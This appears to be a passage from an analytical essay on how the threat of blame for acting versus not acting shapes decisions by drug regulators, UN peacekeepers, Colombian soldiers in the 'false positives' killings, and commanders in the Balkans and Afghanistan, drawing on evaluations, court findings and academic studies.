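Lowering α, the chance of approving an ineffective drug, raises β, the chance of rejecting an effective one, unless the trial is made larger. Suppose a trial would detect 90% of effective drugs when α is 2.5%, and a new drug is as likely to work as not. Setting α at 2.5% then minimises expected harm if wrongly approving a drug is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best α is about 5%. If wrongly rejecting a drug is ten times as bad as wrongly approving one, it is about 18%.

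Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made a fuller calculation of this kind for particular diseases. They estimated the relative harm of the two errors from a study of how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%, because the disease is usually fatal and they assumed it had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they concluded that 2.5% was too lenient.

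The result for prostate cancer complicates the argument about blame. If a regulator feared only bad approvals, its limit should be too strict for every disease, but these estimates suggest that the same limit is too strict for some diseases and too loose for others. Habit or a wish for uniform rules could explain a single limit. The calculation compares that limit with the harms and doesn't show what officials fear.

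The estimates also depend on inputs that are open to dispute. Before the trial begins, somebody has to estimate how likely the drug is to work, and an optimistic company could choose a figure that is too high. Average figures for death and disability do not capture how individual patients weigh a small chance of benefit against side effects. A limit of 27.9% would let more than a quarter of useless drugs pass this test. Companies might respond by testing weaker candidates, which would lower the chance that any given drug works and make the limit too lenient. Regulators also consider side effects and other evidence, so α alone does not determine how cautious they are.

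Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reported that the agency was opening drug trials to Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. That chance is the *p* in the threshold for acting. A conventional test gives only the chance of seeing such good results if the drug did nothing. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the agency's decision to treat the starting probability as information from before the study, though some people dismiss it as subjective belief. The paper points out that conventional trials already use such information to decide how many patients to enrol.

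The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and it may change less than the new methods would allow. The first approach it proposes for judging success is to calibrate the trial to the type I error rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes as somewhat disappointing. A company that followed this approach could use Bayesian methods throughout and still have to meet the same fixed limit on false approvals for pancreatic cancer as for a much milder disease.

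## Peacekeepers under casualty-averse mandates

A UN peacekeeper who steps between an armed group and the villagers it is attacking may kill someone he shouldn't have or, unlike a drug regulator who makes a mistake, be killed himself. His mandate is casualty-averse if his superiors are more likely to punish losses among his troops, or harm the troops cause, than a failure to protect the villagers.

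Aversion to casualties in peacekeeping comes mostly from the governments that supply the troops, and the Security Council does not write it into its mandates. After peacekeepers failed to stop massacres in Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, in 1995, the Council has since 1999 authorised many missions to use force to protect civilians.

### Who can punish a contingent

The UN has no army, so member states lend it units, called contingents, which a force commander appointed by the UN directs in the field. The UN reimburses each government at a flat monthly rate per soldier, so a government receives no more for a contingent that confronts attackers than for one that stays on its base. If a soldier commits a crime on the mission, his own country's courts normally have the sole right to try him. The UN can investigate him and send him home, but it cannot court-martial him.

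A wrongful shooting can therefore put an officer on trial at home. In a confidential UN survey in 2013, troops said they feared court martial, repatriation, loss of financial benefits and even prosecution by the International Criminal Court, according to the *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). One person interviewed for the evaluation said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction." The evaluation does not count how many peacekeepers had suffered such penalties, so it is better evidence of what troops feared than of what happened to them.

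Casualties can end a country's participation. In January 1994 an informant warned the UN force in Rwanda that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. In April they killed ten, Belgium pulled out, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270 while the genocide went on. Attackers have more reason to kill a country's soldiers if they know its government will withdraw them after a few deaths.

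Belgium may be an extreme case, since most UN troops now come from poorer countries that may tolerate more losses. But troop contributors told OIOS that the risks to peacekeepers had risen beyond what they were willing to accept.

Commanders have seldom faced a comparable penalty for failing to intervene. OIOS knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a contingent disobeyed an order, or even mentioned it in routine reports to headquarters. Officers reportedly preferred to stay on good terms with the contingents. In the threshold formula, *H* is large while *G* and *M* are close to zero, much as they were for India's loan officers.

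Courts have occasionally made a government pay, but only after many years. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys after overrunning an area that a Dutch battalion was guarding. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for the deaths of three men whom the battalion had sent off its base. In 2019 it held the state liable for a tenth of the damages for about 350 others, because the court estimated that they would have had a 10% chance of surviving if the troops had let them stay. It did not hold the state liable for failing to defend the town. Liability arose mainly from what the soldiers did to people already on their base, and the state paid the damages, not the officers.

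### An immediate response to one attack in five

OIOS studied eight missions, interviewed 170 individuals or groups, including officials, and reviewed the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council from 2010 to 2013. The reports described 507 attacks on civilians. Missions reported an immediate response, meaning a political or military intervention during the attack, in 101 (20%).

The rate was 68% in Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, and 26% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but below 10% in South Sudan and Haiti. The ten deadliest attacks killed more than 2,200 people, and no mission reported responding to any of them while they were under way.

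When troops were present, they almost never used force. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three said they had ever fired with lethal intent. Troops were most likely to use force to defend themselves or UN staff and property. Even threats were rare, although they could work. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men approached the South Sudanese town of Pibor after destroying a neighbouring town. The UN mission moved armoured vehicles into position alongside the national army, and the attackers withdrew.

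The UN's peacekeeping departments objected that OIOS had defined force too narrowly. They argued that soldiers who escort civilians to safety or secure a building are also carrying out military operations, and that a mission that prevents violence should rarely need to shoot. The criticism of the focus on force is fair, but it does not affect the 20% figure, which included political interventions. That figure counts an unreported response as no response, but the error is probably modest, since missions have good reason to report a successful rescue.

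OIOS listed several causes:

- Members of the Security Council disagreed about when missions should use force, as did the countries that supplied troops, so contingents in the same mission read their mandate differently.
- Governments kept a parallel line of command. Contingent commanders routinely consulted their capitals about orders from the mission, and followed their capital's advice when the two conflicted.
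- Missions did not fully understand their duty to act when the host government could not or would not protect its people.
- Commanders thought they had too few troops, aircraft and weapons for the areas they covered.
- Soldiers feared punishment for using force.
- Guidance left units unsure what to do in difficult cases, for example when intervening might kill more civilians than it saved.

Fear of punishment is only one item on this list, but parallel command also affects soldiers' incentives, because they answer to their own governments as well as to the UN. Some governments attached conditions, known as national caveats, that effectively ruled out force, and most interviewees thought these showed that the governments did not want to endanger their troops. Only a soldier's own government could court-martial him, so he would risk punishment if he disobeyed it to follow a UN order.

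### Distance, equipment and host governments

In most of the incidents, no peacekeepers were at the site and none arrived during the attack. Fear of penalties therefore cannot explain all of the 80% of incidents without an immediate response, since soldiers who were absent did not decide against shooting. But peacekeepers have some influence over how often they are absent. One person OIOS interviewed said troops always arrived late, and others complained of patrols on which soldiers never left their vehicles.

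Peacekeepers who want to avoid danger might patrol where they expect no trouble. OIOS (2026) found little sign of this among UN police in three missions, whose patrols largely went to areas with more incidents. But the finding may not apply to infantry, who have a different role, and the police could still have kept to quiet roads within those areas.

A shortage of equipment can also explain inaction, and the missions themselves emphasise it. The mission in Congo concluded that it had spread its troops so thinly among small bases that it had learned to live alongside the armed groups. OIOS later found less support for this explanation. Its *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) covered missions in the Central African Republic, Congo, Mali and Sudan from March 2014 to July 2017. According to the International Peace Institute (2020),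 a New York think tank, the inspection found that a mission's capability and its distance from an incident had little or no relationship with whether it responded. The response rate was correlated with advance knowledge of where the threat was and with the number of civilians killed.

If equipment and distance had been the main obstacles, missions should have responded more often where they were better equipped or closer. But most of the responses the inspection counted came after the event, and investigating an attack afterwards requires neither speed nor firepower. The result therefore does not rule out poor equipment as a reason why troops fail to stop an attack in progress. Di Razza (2020), in *The Accountability System for the Protection of Civilians in UN Peacekeeping*, still considers it a common reason. She writes that missions usually receive enough warning but often lack the means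 to respond quickly.

OIOS found that host governments in at least two missions blocked roads, restricted flights or harassed staff. A mission also needs the host government's consent to stay in the country, so commanders regarded using force against government soldiers as unrealistic, even when those soldiers were attacking civilians. Peacekeepers in this position may hold back because a firefight with the national army could end the mission, even if they fear no personal penalty.

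Some UN leaders seem to have used the host government's role as an excuse for not using force. When the rebel group M23 took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN troops in the city did not use force to stop it. UN leaders argued that they could only support the Congolese army, which had fled, but the mission also had a general mandate to protect civilians.

A few months later, the Security Council gave the Congo mission an Intervention Brigade with explicit orders to go on the offensive. The mission threatened M23 with force and fought it, and the group surrendered before the end of 2013. OIOS concluded that a clear mandate matters more than anything else to a mission's willingness to fight. The episode fits that view, but the brigade also brought new soldiers from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, whose governments had agreed to fight before sending them. The Council's orders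 and the wishes of the soldiers' governments therefore changed at the same time. Other contingents already had authority to use force, but many peacekeepers still believed their job was to prevent violence, not to fight. This suggests that new orders do little if the soldiers' own governments disagree with them.

### Malakal, Juba and Kamanyola

Cases in which troops were close to an attack are the most informative, because distance cannot explain what they did. In February 2016, fighting broke out in Malakal, South Sudan, inside a camp that the UN mission ran for about 47,000 displaced people. Government soldiers entered through a breach in the fence and joined in. At least 30 people died, and a third of the camp burned. According to case studies by the International Peace Institute (2020), UN troops reportedly refused to enter the area of the fighting and abandoned their position. One unit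 asked for written confirmation that it could use lethal force, which would have shifted responsibility to whoever signed it. On the second night, after attackers fired on UN armoured vehicles, the troops fired back and drove the attackers out of the camp.

The peacekeepers evidently had the weapons to stop the attack, and began using them when they could claim self-defence, which carries far less legal risk. However, investigators found that the mission had avoided engaging the fighters because it feared hitting displaced people. The camp was crowded and some attackers wore civilian clothes, so some of that caution may have been justified. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group that studied the attack, still judged that faster and firmer action would probably have saved lives. It also reported failures unrelated to the fear of shooting. Nobody had repaired the fence, and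 the mission's civilian leaders did not convene a crisis team until 16 hours after the violence began.

Five months later, government and opposition forces fought around the mission's main base in Juba, the capital. The mission had more than 1,800 infantry from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal there, and they received conflicting orders. Government soldiers attacked a residential compound 1.2 kilometres away, where they killed, raped and robbed civilians, including aid workers. The mission's operations centre repeatedly asked for troops to go to the compound, but every contingent declined, saying that its soldiers were fully committed. An independent investigation concluded that the mission had underused its infantry. The troops did face real danger, though, as two Chinese peacekeepers died and gunfire or shells hit 182 buildings on the base.

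In September 2017 Congolese soldiers and police fired on protesting Burundian refugees at Kamanyola, in Congo, killing 39. The peacekeepers' base was only a few hundred metres away. The mission expected its troops to respond within 15 minutes, but they took at least two hours after hearing about the shooting. The officer in temporary charge consulted his superiors at length instead of sending a patrol. Some peacekeepers may also have thought that their mandate applied less when national forces were doing the shooting.

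The effect of fear of punishment cannot be isolated in any of the three cases, because government forces took part in all of them. But distance was not a factor at Malakal or Kamanyola and was only a minor one in Juba, and the missions had substantial forces on hand in Malakal and Juba. Officers at Malakal and Kamanyola also delayed in the way fear of blame would predict, by seeking someone else's authority before they acted.

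### Who paid for these failures

After Malakal, a UN board of inquiry recommended decisive action against contingents that failed to protect civilians, up to sending home commanders or whole units. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, the UN repatriated only the commander of the Rwandan battalion. The Indian commander was already due to leave at the end of his contingent's tour. Officials expected the UN to send the Ethiopian contingent home, but geopolitical considerations prevented it. After Kamanyola, a senior official told the International Peace Institute that the Pakistani battalion involved never faced sanctions and left on its normal rotation.

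The UN imposed the heaviest penalty over Juba. In November 2016, a day after the investigation's findings came out, it dismissed the mission's force commander, Lieutenant-General Johnson Ondieki of Kenya. Kenya protested that he was taking the blame for structural failures and withdrew all its troops from South Sudan. In one of his first acts as Secretary-General, António Guterres publicly praised Kenya and offered it command of the mission in Darfur.

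The dismissal shows why it is so hard to penalise inaction. Ondieki may well have led badly, but the contingents that had declined to send help were Chinese, Ethiopian, Indian and Nepalese, and their officers answered to their own governments. Those governments can also withdraw their troops whenever they like. If the UN punishes a contingent severely, it may lose troops who were protecting people simply by being there, whereas a city can discipline police officers for neglect without risking the loss of the entire force. According to the International Peace Institute, UN headquarters has since avoided such drastic measures.

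The UN's internal investigators examine misconduct by individuals, which does not include failures to protect civilians. Of the 421 investigations into misconduct in peace operations that they completed in 2025, 38% concerned sexual exploitation and abuse and 32% fraud, according to *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026). Di Razza describes sanctions for failing to protect civilians as inconsistent, secretive and highly politicised, and adds that peacekeepers have few incentives to protect civilians proactively.

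### Attempts to make inaction costly

In the draft of its 2014 evaluation, OIOS recommended that headquarters regularly report to the Security Council each case in which a contingent failed to follow orders about protecting civilians, along with the outcome. The peacekeeping departments replied that such cases were "exceedingly rare" and questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss them. In the final version, OIOS recommended only that headquarters take up each case with the government concerned, and wrote that the Secretary-General "may consider" telling the Council if the problem was systemic or serious.

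Some contributing governments accepted stricter duties voluntarily. A conference in Rwanda in May 2015 produced the Kigali Principles, a set of 18 non-binding pledges. Governments that endorse them promise to let their commanders use force to protect civilians without first consulting the capital, and to discipline their own personnel for failing to act when circumstances warrant it. The first promise addresses parallel command, and the second addresses the missing penalty for inaction by leaving punishment to the contributing government, the only authority that can impose much of it. Nobody enforces the pledges, however, and Rwanda's battalion was among those criticised for their conduct at Malakal nine months later.

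*Improving Security of United Nations Peacekeepers*, a December 2017 report led by the Brazilian general Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, argued that peacekeepers seldom die because they took the initiative, and that more die because inaction lets armed groups choose when and where to attack. If so, a commander who stays on his base to protect his soldiers is putting them in more danger, and better information could change his mind without any new penalty.

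The report's argument is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of experienced people and on reviews of particular attacks, not on a comparison of similar units that behaved differently. Units in the most dangerous places may be both more passive and more likely to lose soldiers, so the danger itself could explain the losses. Even if the report is right, a commander may not benefit from confronting an armed group. His contingent usually goes home within a year, so he faces the danger while his successors get most of the resulting safety.

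OIOS's data suggest that no peacekeeper had ever died while standing between attackers and civilians, but troops had done this so rarely that the absence of deaths is weak evidence that intervention is safe.

After Juba, the UN ordered more training based on real incidents and asked every contributor to confirm in writing that its troops would patrol on foot outside their bases, by day and by night. Almost all the countries supplying infantry agreed. In 2018 the Security Council passed a resolution on peacekeepers' performance, and the UN introduced a system for planning each mission's work and measuring its results. Seven years later, an OIOS audit found that headquarters still needed to do much more to help missions use that system.

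The 2018 inspection's figures don't show that troops had become much more likely to intervene during an attack since 2013. Missions reported responding to 62% of incidents, compared with 20% in the earlier study, but 64% of those responses came after the incident and only 12% came before it. If the remaining 24% came during the attack, missions intervened during about 15% of incidents and acted in advance in another 7%. The two studies used different records and covered partly different missions, so the small difference between 15% and 20% means little.

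UN bodies have also disagreed about how far a lack of resources excuses failure. In 2010 the Secretary-General proposed a definition of accountability that depended on available resources and outside constraints. The General Assembly rejected it in favour of one that applies "without qualification or exception". Di Razza warns that holding people to account becomes contentious when they lack the means to do their job. In Prendergast's model of policing, officers who risk punishment however carefully they work have a reason to withdraw. Governments that expect blame for attacks their troops could not have reached may likewise decide not to send troops.

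OIOS evaluated the South Sudan mission's protection of civilians again in 2025. According to the office's annual summary, it concluded that the mission had strengthened links between the government and communities, improved the security forces' capacities, supported conflict prevention and improved safety. OIOS's *Evaluation of the United Nations Mission in South Sudan* made five recommendations, none of them classed as critical. In 2018, OIOS's *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* had made five critical recommendations about other missions' responses to attacks.

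This is a much more favourable verdict than in 2014, when OIOS called the mission highly ineffective once civilians were being harmed. In 2022, NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, also described the mission's move from protection at fixed sites to more mobile protection. But the achievements in OIOS's summary mostly concern prevention, which it had already praised in 2014, so they do not show that troops had become readier to confront attackers. The improvements in safety also did not reach the whole country. Global Issues' *Rise in violence against civilians in South Sudan* (2025) cites the mission's own count, which shows a 51% rise in 2024 in the number of civilians harmed by armed groups and parties to the conflict.

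### Protection by presence

A mission that rarely fights can still save many lives. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, 2013) compared monthly troop numbers and civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Killings of civilians fell substantially as the UN sent more soldiers and police. Some of the fall could reflect the UN sending troops to wars that were already calming down. But the UN tends to send peacekeepers to harder conflicts, which would make missions look less effective than they are.

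These results are compatible with OIOS's because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that armed groups in a region would carry out 1,000 attacks without peacekeepers, and that UN bases deter 600 of them. If troops respond to 80 of the other 400, an inspector finds a response rate of 20%, but the mission has prevented 60% of the attacks. Suppose the UN then closes half the bases and trains the remaining troops to respond to 40% of attacks. If the smaller presence deters only 300 attacks, civilians suffer 700 attacks instead of 400, even though the response rate has doubled.

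Even soldiers with no reputation for fighting can deter attackers. They act as witnesses and make it harder for armed groups to move unnoticed, and attackers cannot be sure that a particular unit will stay passive. Their bases also give people a place to flee to. Van der Lijn's *Protection of civilians* reports that the South Sudan mission was sheltering more than 200,000 people at seven sites at the end of 2016, the year of the violence in Malakal and Juba.

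Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson (2019), in *Protection Through Presence*, found that rebel violence against civilians fell in the parts of each country where peacekeepers were stationed, but violence by government forces did not. This supports the explanation based on host governments, since fear of penalties alone would make peacekeepers hesitate to shoot at rebels too. Felix Haass and Nadine Ansorg (2018), in *Better peacekeepers, better protection?*, found less violence against civilians where more of the troops came from countries that spend heavily on their armies. Good equipment may therefore help to deter attacks even if it has little influence on whether a mission responds to them.

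The Global Observatory points out that the shelters in South Sudan clearly protected large numbers of people, while there was little concrete evidence that patrolling elsewhere deterred violence. It adds that the mission's military side collected very little of the information needed to tell whether patrols worked. Without that information, a commander who sends soldiers on a dangerous patrol cannot show his government that the patrol prevented any attacks, although the government can see the risk he took.

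Troop numbers are falling in South Sudan. The Security Council lowered the maximum size of the force when it renewed the mission's mandate in April 2026 (International Peace Institute, 2026). If troops protect civilians mostly by being present, the reduction could leave civilians less safe even if the remaining troops become more willing to intervene.

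## Soldiers pressed for results and soldiers restrained from harm

A national army, unlike the UN, can promote its own soldiers, transfer them and put them on trial. It can therefore press them hard for results or hold them strictly to account for harm. Colombia's army pressed hard for results in the 2000s, and the US-led force in Afghanistan moved towards strict accountability for harm in 2009.

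### Colombia's false positives

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002, when voters had lost faith in peace talks with the country's left-wing guerrillas. His government expanded the army and rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas. Some units responded by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. They lured some of the victims from home with offers of work. Colombians call these killings "false positives". Some of the staging was careless, and photographs show one dead man wearing his right boot on his left foot.

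*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes how a kill could bring a soldier money, medals, promotion or leave. One soldier recalled that men tried to "earn" time off before important holidays. A secret directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups. It capped the number of rewards for killing or capturing leaders, but not ordinary fighters. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and a unit could justify a killing with intelligence it gathered later. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them.

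Soldiers were much more likely to be penalised for reporting no kills than for murder. Infobae's *Yo te perdoné* (2026) reports that Diego Junco Parra, who led a cavalry platoon in 2006 and 2007, told a court that soldiers who reported no kills faced reprimands, threats of transfer and marks on their records. He admitted that every death he reported from that posting was unlawful. The UN investigator Philip Alston cited estimates that up to 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

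For the Colombian soldiers, *M* in the threshold formula was high and *H* was close to zero, so they had reason to shoot people who were probably not guerrillas. The formula understates the problem because it assumes that an agent earns the gain *G* only when the action was warranted. The soldiers earned it for any body that passed as a guerrilla's.

Acemoglu and colleagues model an officer who can put effort into killing guerrillas or into killing civilians and disguising them. In simplified form, his superiors see

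measured success = guerrillas killed + α × civilians killed

where α, between 0 and 1, is how easily he can pass off a civilian as a guerrilla. Weak local courts raise α. They should therefore increase the killing of civilians, but not necessarily the killing of guerrillas. If the civilians had instead died by accident in heavier fighting, places with weak courts should also have seen more guerrillas killed.

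To test this, the researchers used records from CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that gathers reports from newspapers and local clergy. The records cover 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. The table shows yearly averages per 100 municipalities.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 1.0 | 13.2 | 0.7 |
| Civilians killed in them | 2.2 | 20.7 | 0.8 |
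| Incidents in which government forces killed real fighters | 41 | 44 | 6 |
| Real fighters killed | 127 | 87 | 19 |

Many things changed in Colombia over these years, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared municipalities with one another. To measure how weak the courts were, they looked at complaints made against public servants before the rewards began and calculated the share that concerned judicial officials. They measured career pressure by the share of local brigades under a colonel, because promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The army was growing so fast, from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000, that it had to put colonels in charge of brigades that only generals had commanded before.

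False positives increased more in municipalities where colonels led more of the brigades and in those where courts were weaker. These municipalities showed no sign of diverging from the rest in the year before the rewards began. Killings of real fighters did not increase more where courts were weaker, which counts against the explanation that civilians died by accident.

The two factors account for only a small part of the killing. The estimates imply that false positives would have been 6% to 7% lower if generals had led every brigade, and about 10% lower if every municipality had the best courts. Neither change would have altered the number of real fighters killed by much more than 2%. The comparison cannot measure the effect of the rewards, because the rewards applied everywhere. The evidence that they drove the thirteenfold rise in incidents is therefore mostly timing and testimony.

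The result for colonels is the less secure of the two. It shrinks by 30% to 50% when the analysis includes a separate trend for each municipality, and colonels led almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their estimates are not causal effects.

The history of one brigade shows how career pressure might have worked. The brigade reported 181 kills a year under a colonel and 60 a year after a general took over. One of the colonel's subordinates, who confessed to 57 false positives, said that the colonel wanted his brigade to top the army's rankings and that men who missed their quota lost their posts. But the general also investigated the killings and fired the subordinate, so the change in the commander's rank may not explain the whole drop.

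The practice almost stopped after 2008, even though colonels led more brigades by then. Press reports about 22 murdered men from Soacha, near Bogotá, had pushed the government to end the rewards. It also dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. Because the rewards ended just as punishment became more likely, one cannot tell from the data which change mattered more.

The pressure for kills did not visibly improve security either. Where colonels led more brigades, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall relative to other places, and government attacks on these groups became less frequent.

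CINEP cautiously counts 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, has put the number at at least 6,402 for 2002 to 2008 alone, according to Infobae's *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). On the Caribbean coast, the JEP (2025) reviewed a representative sample of 796 deaths that army units had reported as operational results and found that 604 of them, about three in four, were unlawful.

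In November 2026 the court named ten retired generals as most responsible for the spread of the practice between 2005 and 2008. The court found that the army had in effect adopted a policy of treating kills as the main measure of success, according to Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026). It established the circumstances of 2,702 of the killings, 856 of them in 2007. That year there were more than eight such victims for every victim of military action by the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, according to NTN24's *Las víctimas aumentaron cuando la actividad de las guerrillas y paramilitares disminuía*.

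Colonels may have had the most to gain in their careers from a high count, but the court found that their superiors promoted the targets and rankings. Mario Montoya, a former army commander and one of the ten generals charged, says that his subordinates deceived him and that he issued many orders to protect human rights, according to Blu Radio's *Imputan al general (r) Mario Montoya y otros 9 generales*.

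Some officers were eventually punished. Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses al coronel* (2026) reports that a retired colonel, Juan Carlos Figueroa, was sentenced over 38 killings. The court also ordered the withdrawal of the decorations he had received for operational results. Ordinary courts had never investigated or tried any of these killings, so he had little reason to expect a penalty when he committed them.

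### Body counts in Vietnam

The US Army had pressed its soldiers in a similar way in Vietnam, where it made the "body count" its central measure of success. Acemoglu and colleagues cite histories in which senior officers set quotas for kills and some soldiers with confirmed kills got three days at the beach. Troops commonly assumed that any dead Vietnamese person was an enemy fighter, so a unit could raise its count by killing civilians or by counting civilians who had died anyway as enemy fighters. Inflated counts alone therefore do not show how many people died because of the quotas.

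In both wars, soldiers decided who was an enemy and then collected the reward for killing him. Acemoglu and colleagues quote Prendergast, the economist who modelled the Los Angeles police, advising against performance pay wherever the same person identifies a problem and fixes it.

### Force protection in the Balkans

In the Balkans, American commanders had more to fear from losing soldiers than from achieving too little. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, in October 1993, and the United States withdrew its troops within six months. When NATO entered Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement, American units prioritised "force protection", which meant avoiding losses among their own troops. They wore helmets and body armour and travelled in convoys, while British soldiers often patrolled in berets.

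NATO's troops in Bosnia arrested no war-crimes suspects until July 1997. Fear of casualties was one likely reason, but commanders also read their mandate narrowly and worried that arrests might restart the war.

Force protection can make both overreach and underperformance more likely. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid missiles and anti-aircraft guns. No NATO airman died in combat in 78 days of bombing. But in April, pilots mistook refugees for a military convoy and killed about 70. Guided bombs can hit their targets from that height, but pilots have more difficulty seeing who is there. Pilots who fly lower to spare civilians risk their own lives. Penalties for either troop losses or civilian harm can therefore increase the other.

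### Courageous restraint in Afghanistan

Soldiers on the ground face the same conflict. In the Carnegie Council interview *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), retired US special forces colonel Joseph Felter describes a platoon under fire from a building in an Afghan village. Its commander can call in an air strike, which is safest for his soldiers but may kill a family inside. He can attack on foot so that his soldiers see whom they are shooting, but some of his soldiers may die. He can also walk away.

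In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of ISAF, the international force in Afghanistan, issued a directive telling leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Soldiers could still defend themselves, but McChrystal acknowledged that restraint would put them at risk. He considered the risk of alienating Afghans greater, because he did not think ISAF could win by killing more Taliban. The policy became known as "courageous restraint". A British general proposed a medal for it, but the idea never gained wide support.

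Felter and the political scientist Jacob Shapiro defend the policy in an essay in Sagan's *The Changing Rules of War* (2017). Felter had led the ISAF team that advised troops on fighting insurgents and explained the commander's intentions to them, so he is not a neutral witness. But they also report soldiers' objections to the policy. In one case, Army Rangers came under fire from a thick-walled compound, and one was seriously wounded. When grenades and rockets failed to stop the shooting, the Rangers asked for a helicopter to fire a missile, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw.

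Another Ranger commander said that his men complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble with ISAF's leaders. They had reason to fear this, because even a careful raid could lead to an accusation, a risk that careful police officers also face in Prendergast's model. In Ghazni province, Rangers shot an armed man, and a bullet passed through him and hit a woman they could not see. The unit's inquiry supported the Rangers' account, but an Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that there had been no Taliban in the house and that the Americans had killed several women and children.

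General David Petraeus took over in July 2010 and revised the directive. He gave the protection of civilians and of soldiers equal moral weight, and barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions. If every level of command adds a little caution to avoid blame, a platoon may face a much stricter rule than the general intended. Petraeus still told his troops to redouble their efforts to avoid killing civilians.

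ISAF's soldiers appear to have changed their behaviour. According to its records, they killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the directive and about 0.02 afterwards. In the following year, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. But the decline per incident began in late May 2009, several weeks before the directive. Felter and Shapiro attribute this decline to the command's growing emphasis on civilian deaths, so the directive itself may have caused only part of it.

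Total civilian deaths rose sharply, because insurgents caused most of them. Throughout 2009, insurgents killed or wounded about 0.15 civilians per combat incident. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed to the rise by protecting some Taliban fighters. The two sides together killed or wounded about 0.19 civilians per incident before the directive and 0.17 after it, so if restraint led to just 12% more combat incidents, as many civilians would be killed or wounded as before.

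The effect of restraint on soldiers' own safety is also hard to measure. More coalition troops died in 2010 than in 2009, but there were many more of them in Afghanistan, and many were fighting in Taliban strongholds.

### Attacks and tips after civilian deaths

McChrystal's argument depends on how civilians react when soldiers harm them. Felter and Shapiro summarise earlier research on this, much of it done by them with colleagues such as Luke Condra. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about two additional insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. In 2007 and early 2008, a typical incident also led to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the province the following week.

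Heavy fighting could cause both civilian deaths and later attacks, even if civilians did not change sides. The fall in tips is better evidence for McChrystal's view because it is a change in civilians' own behaviour, although heavy fighting might also keep informants at home.

An April 2010 ISAF study in Afghanistan found that attacks on coalition forces increased after ISAF killed civilians and also, though by much less, after the Taliban killed civilians. Felter explains that many Afghans blamed the Americans for bringing the war to them. It is unclear how long the effect lasted, since the essay gives 14 weeks for deaths caused by ISAF, while Felter told the Carnegie Council it lasted three weeks.

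These studies measure what follows a civilian death, not the overall effect of the directive, which also spared some insurgents. A commander who avoids one civilian death may prevent two later attacks, but if he does so by letting a bomb-maker escape, he may also allow several others.

Soldiers who show restraint can also get information they would otherwise lack. In January 2010, a crowd in Garmsir, in Helmand province, stoned a group of US Marines over a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules allowed them to use force, but they held back until the crowd learned the truth and left. In the following months, their battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because of tips from residents. A unit disciplined enough to hold its fire may also have been good at winning trust in other ways,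 so its restraint that day may not fully explain the tips.

### Civilians whom a strike might have saved

Dunlap (2016), a retired Air Force major general, argues in *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War* that American rules for drone strikes ignored the harm that could follow from not striking. The policy required "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians, but no formal estimate of how many civilians might die if the target lived. An official could expect criticism for approving a strike that went wrong, but no blame for refusing to strike a target who went on to kill people.

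Dunlap calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for the carelessness of people who are insured against a risk. The law of war does not remove the hazard, because its proportionality rule forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage but does not tell commanders when they should attack to save lives. Dunlap accepts that political or strategic concerns can justify stricter limits than the law requires. He wants policies on force to include an assessment of the harm from not acting, and governments to consider holding officials accountable when inaction causes needless suffering.

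He illustrates the problem with the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which officials delay a strike on suicide bombers because a girl has started selling bread nearby. The film's bombers are about to attack a market, but real officials usually know much less about what a target will do, how many people he will kill, and whether the police could stop him or an associate would take his place.

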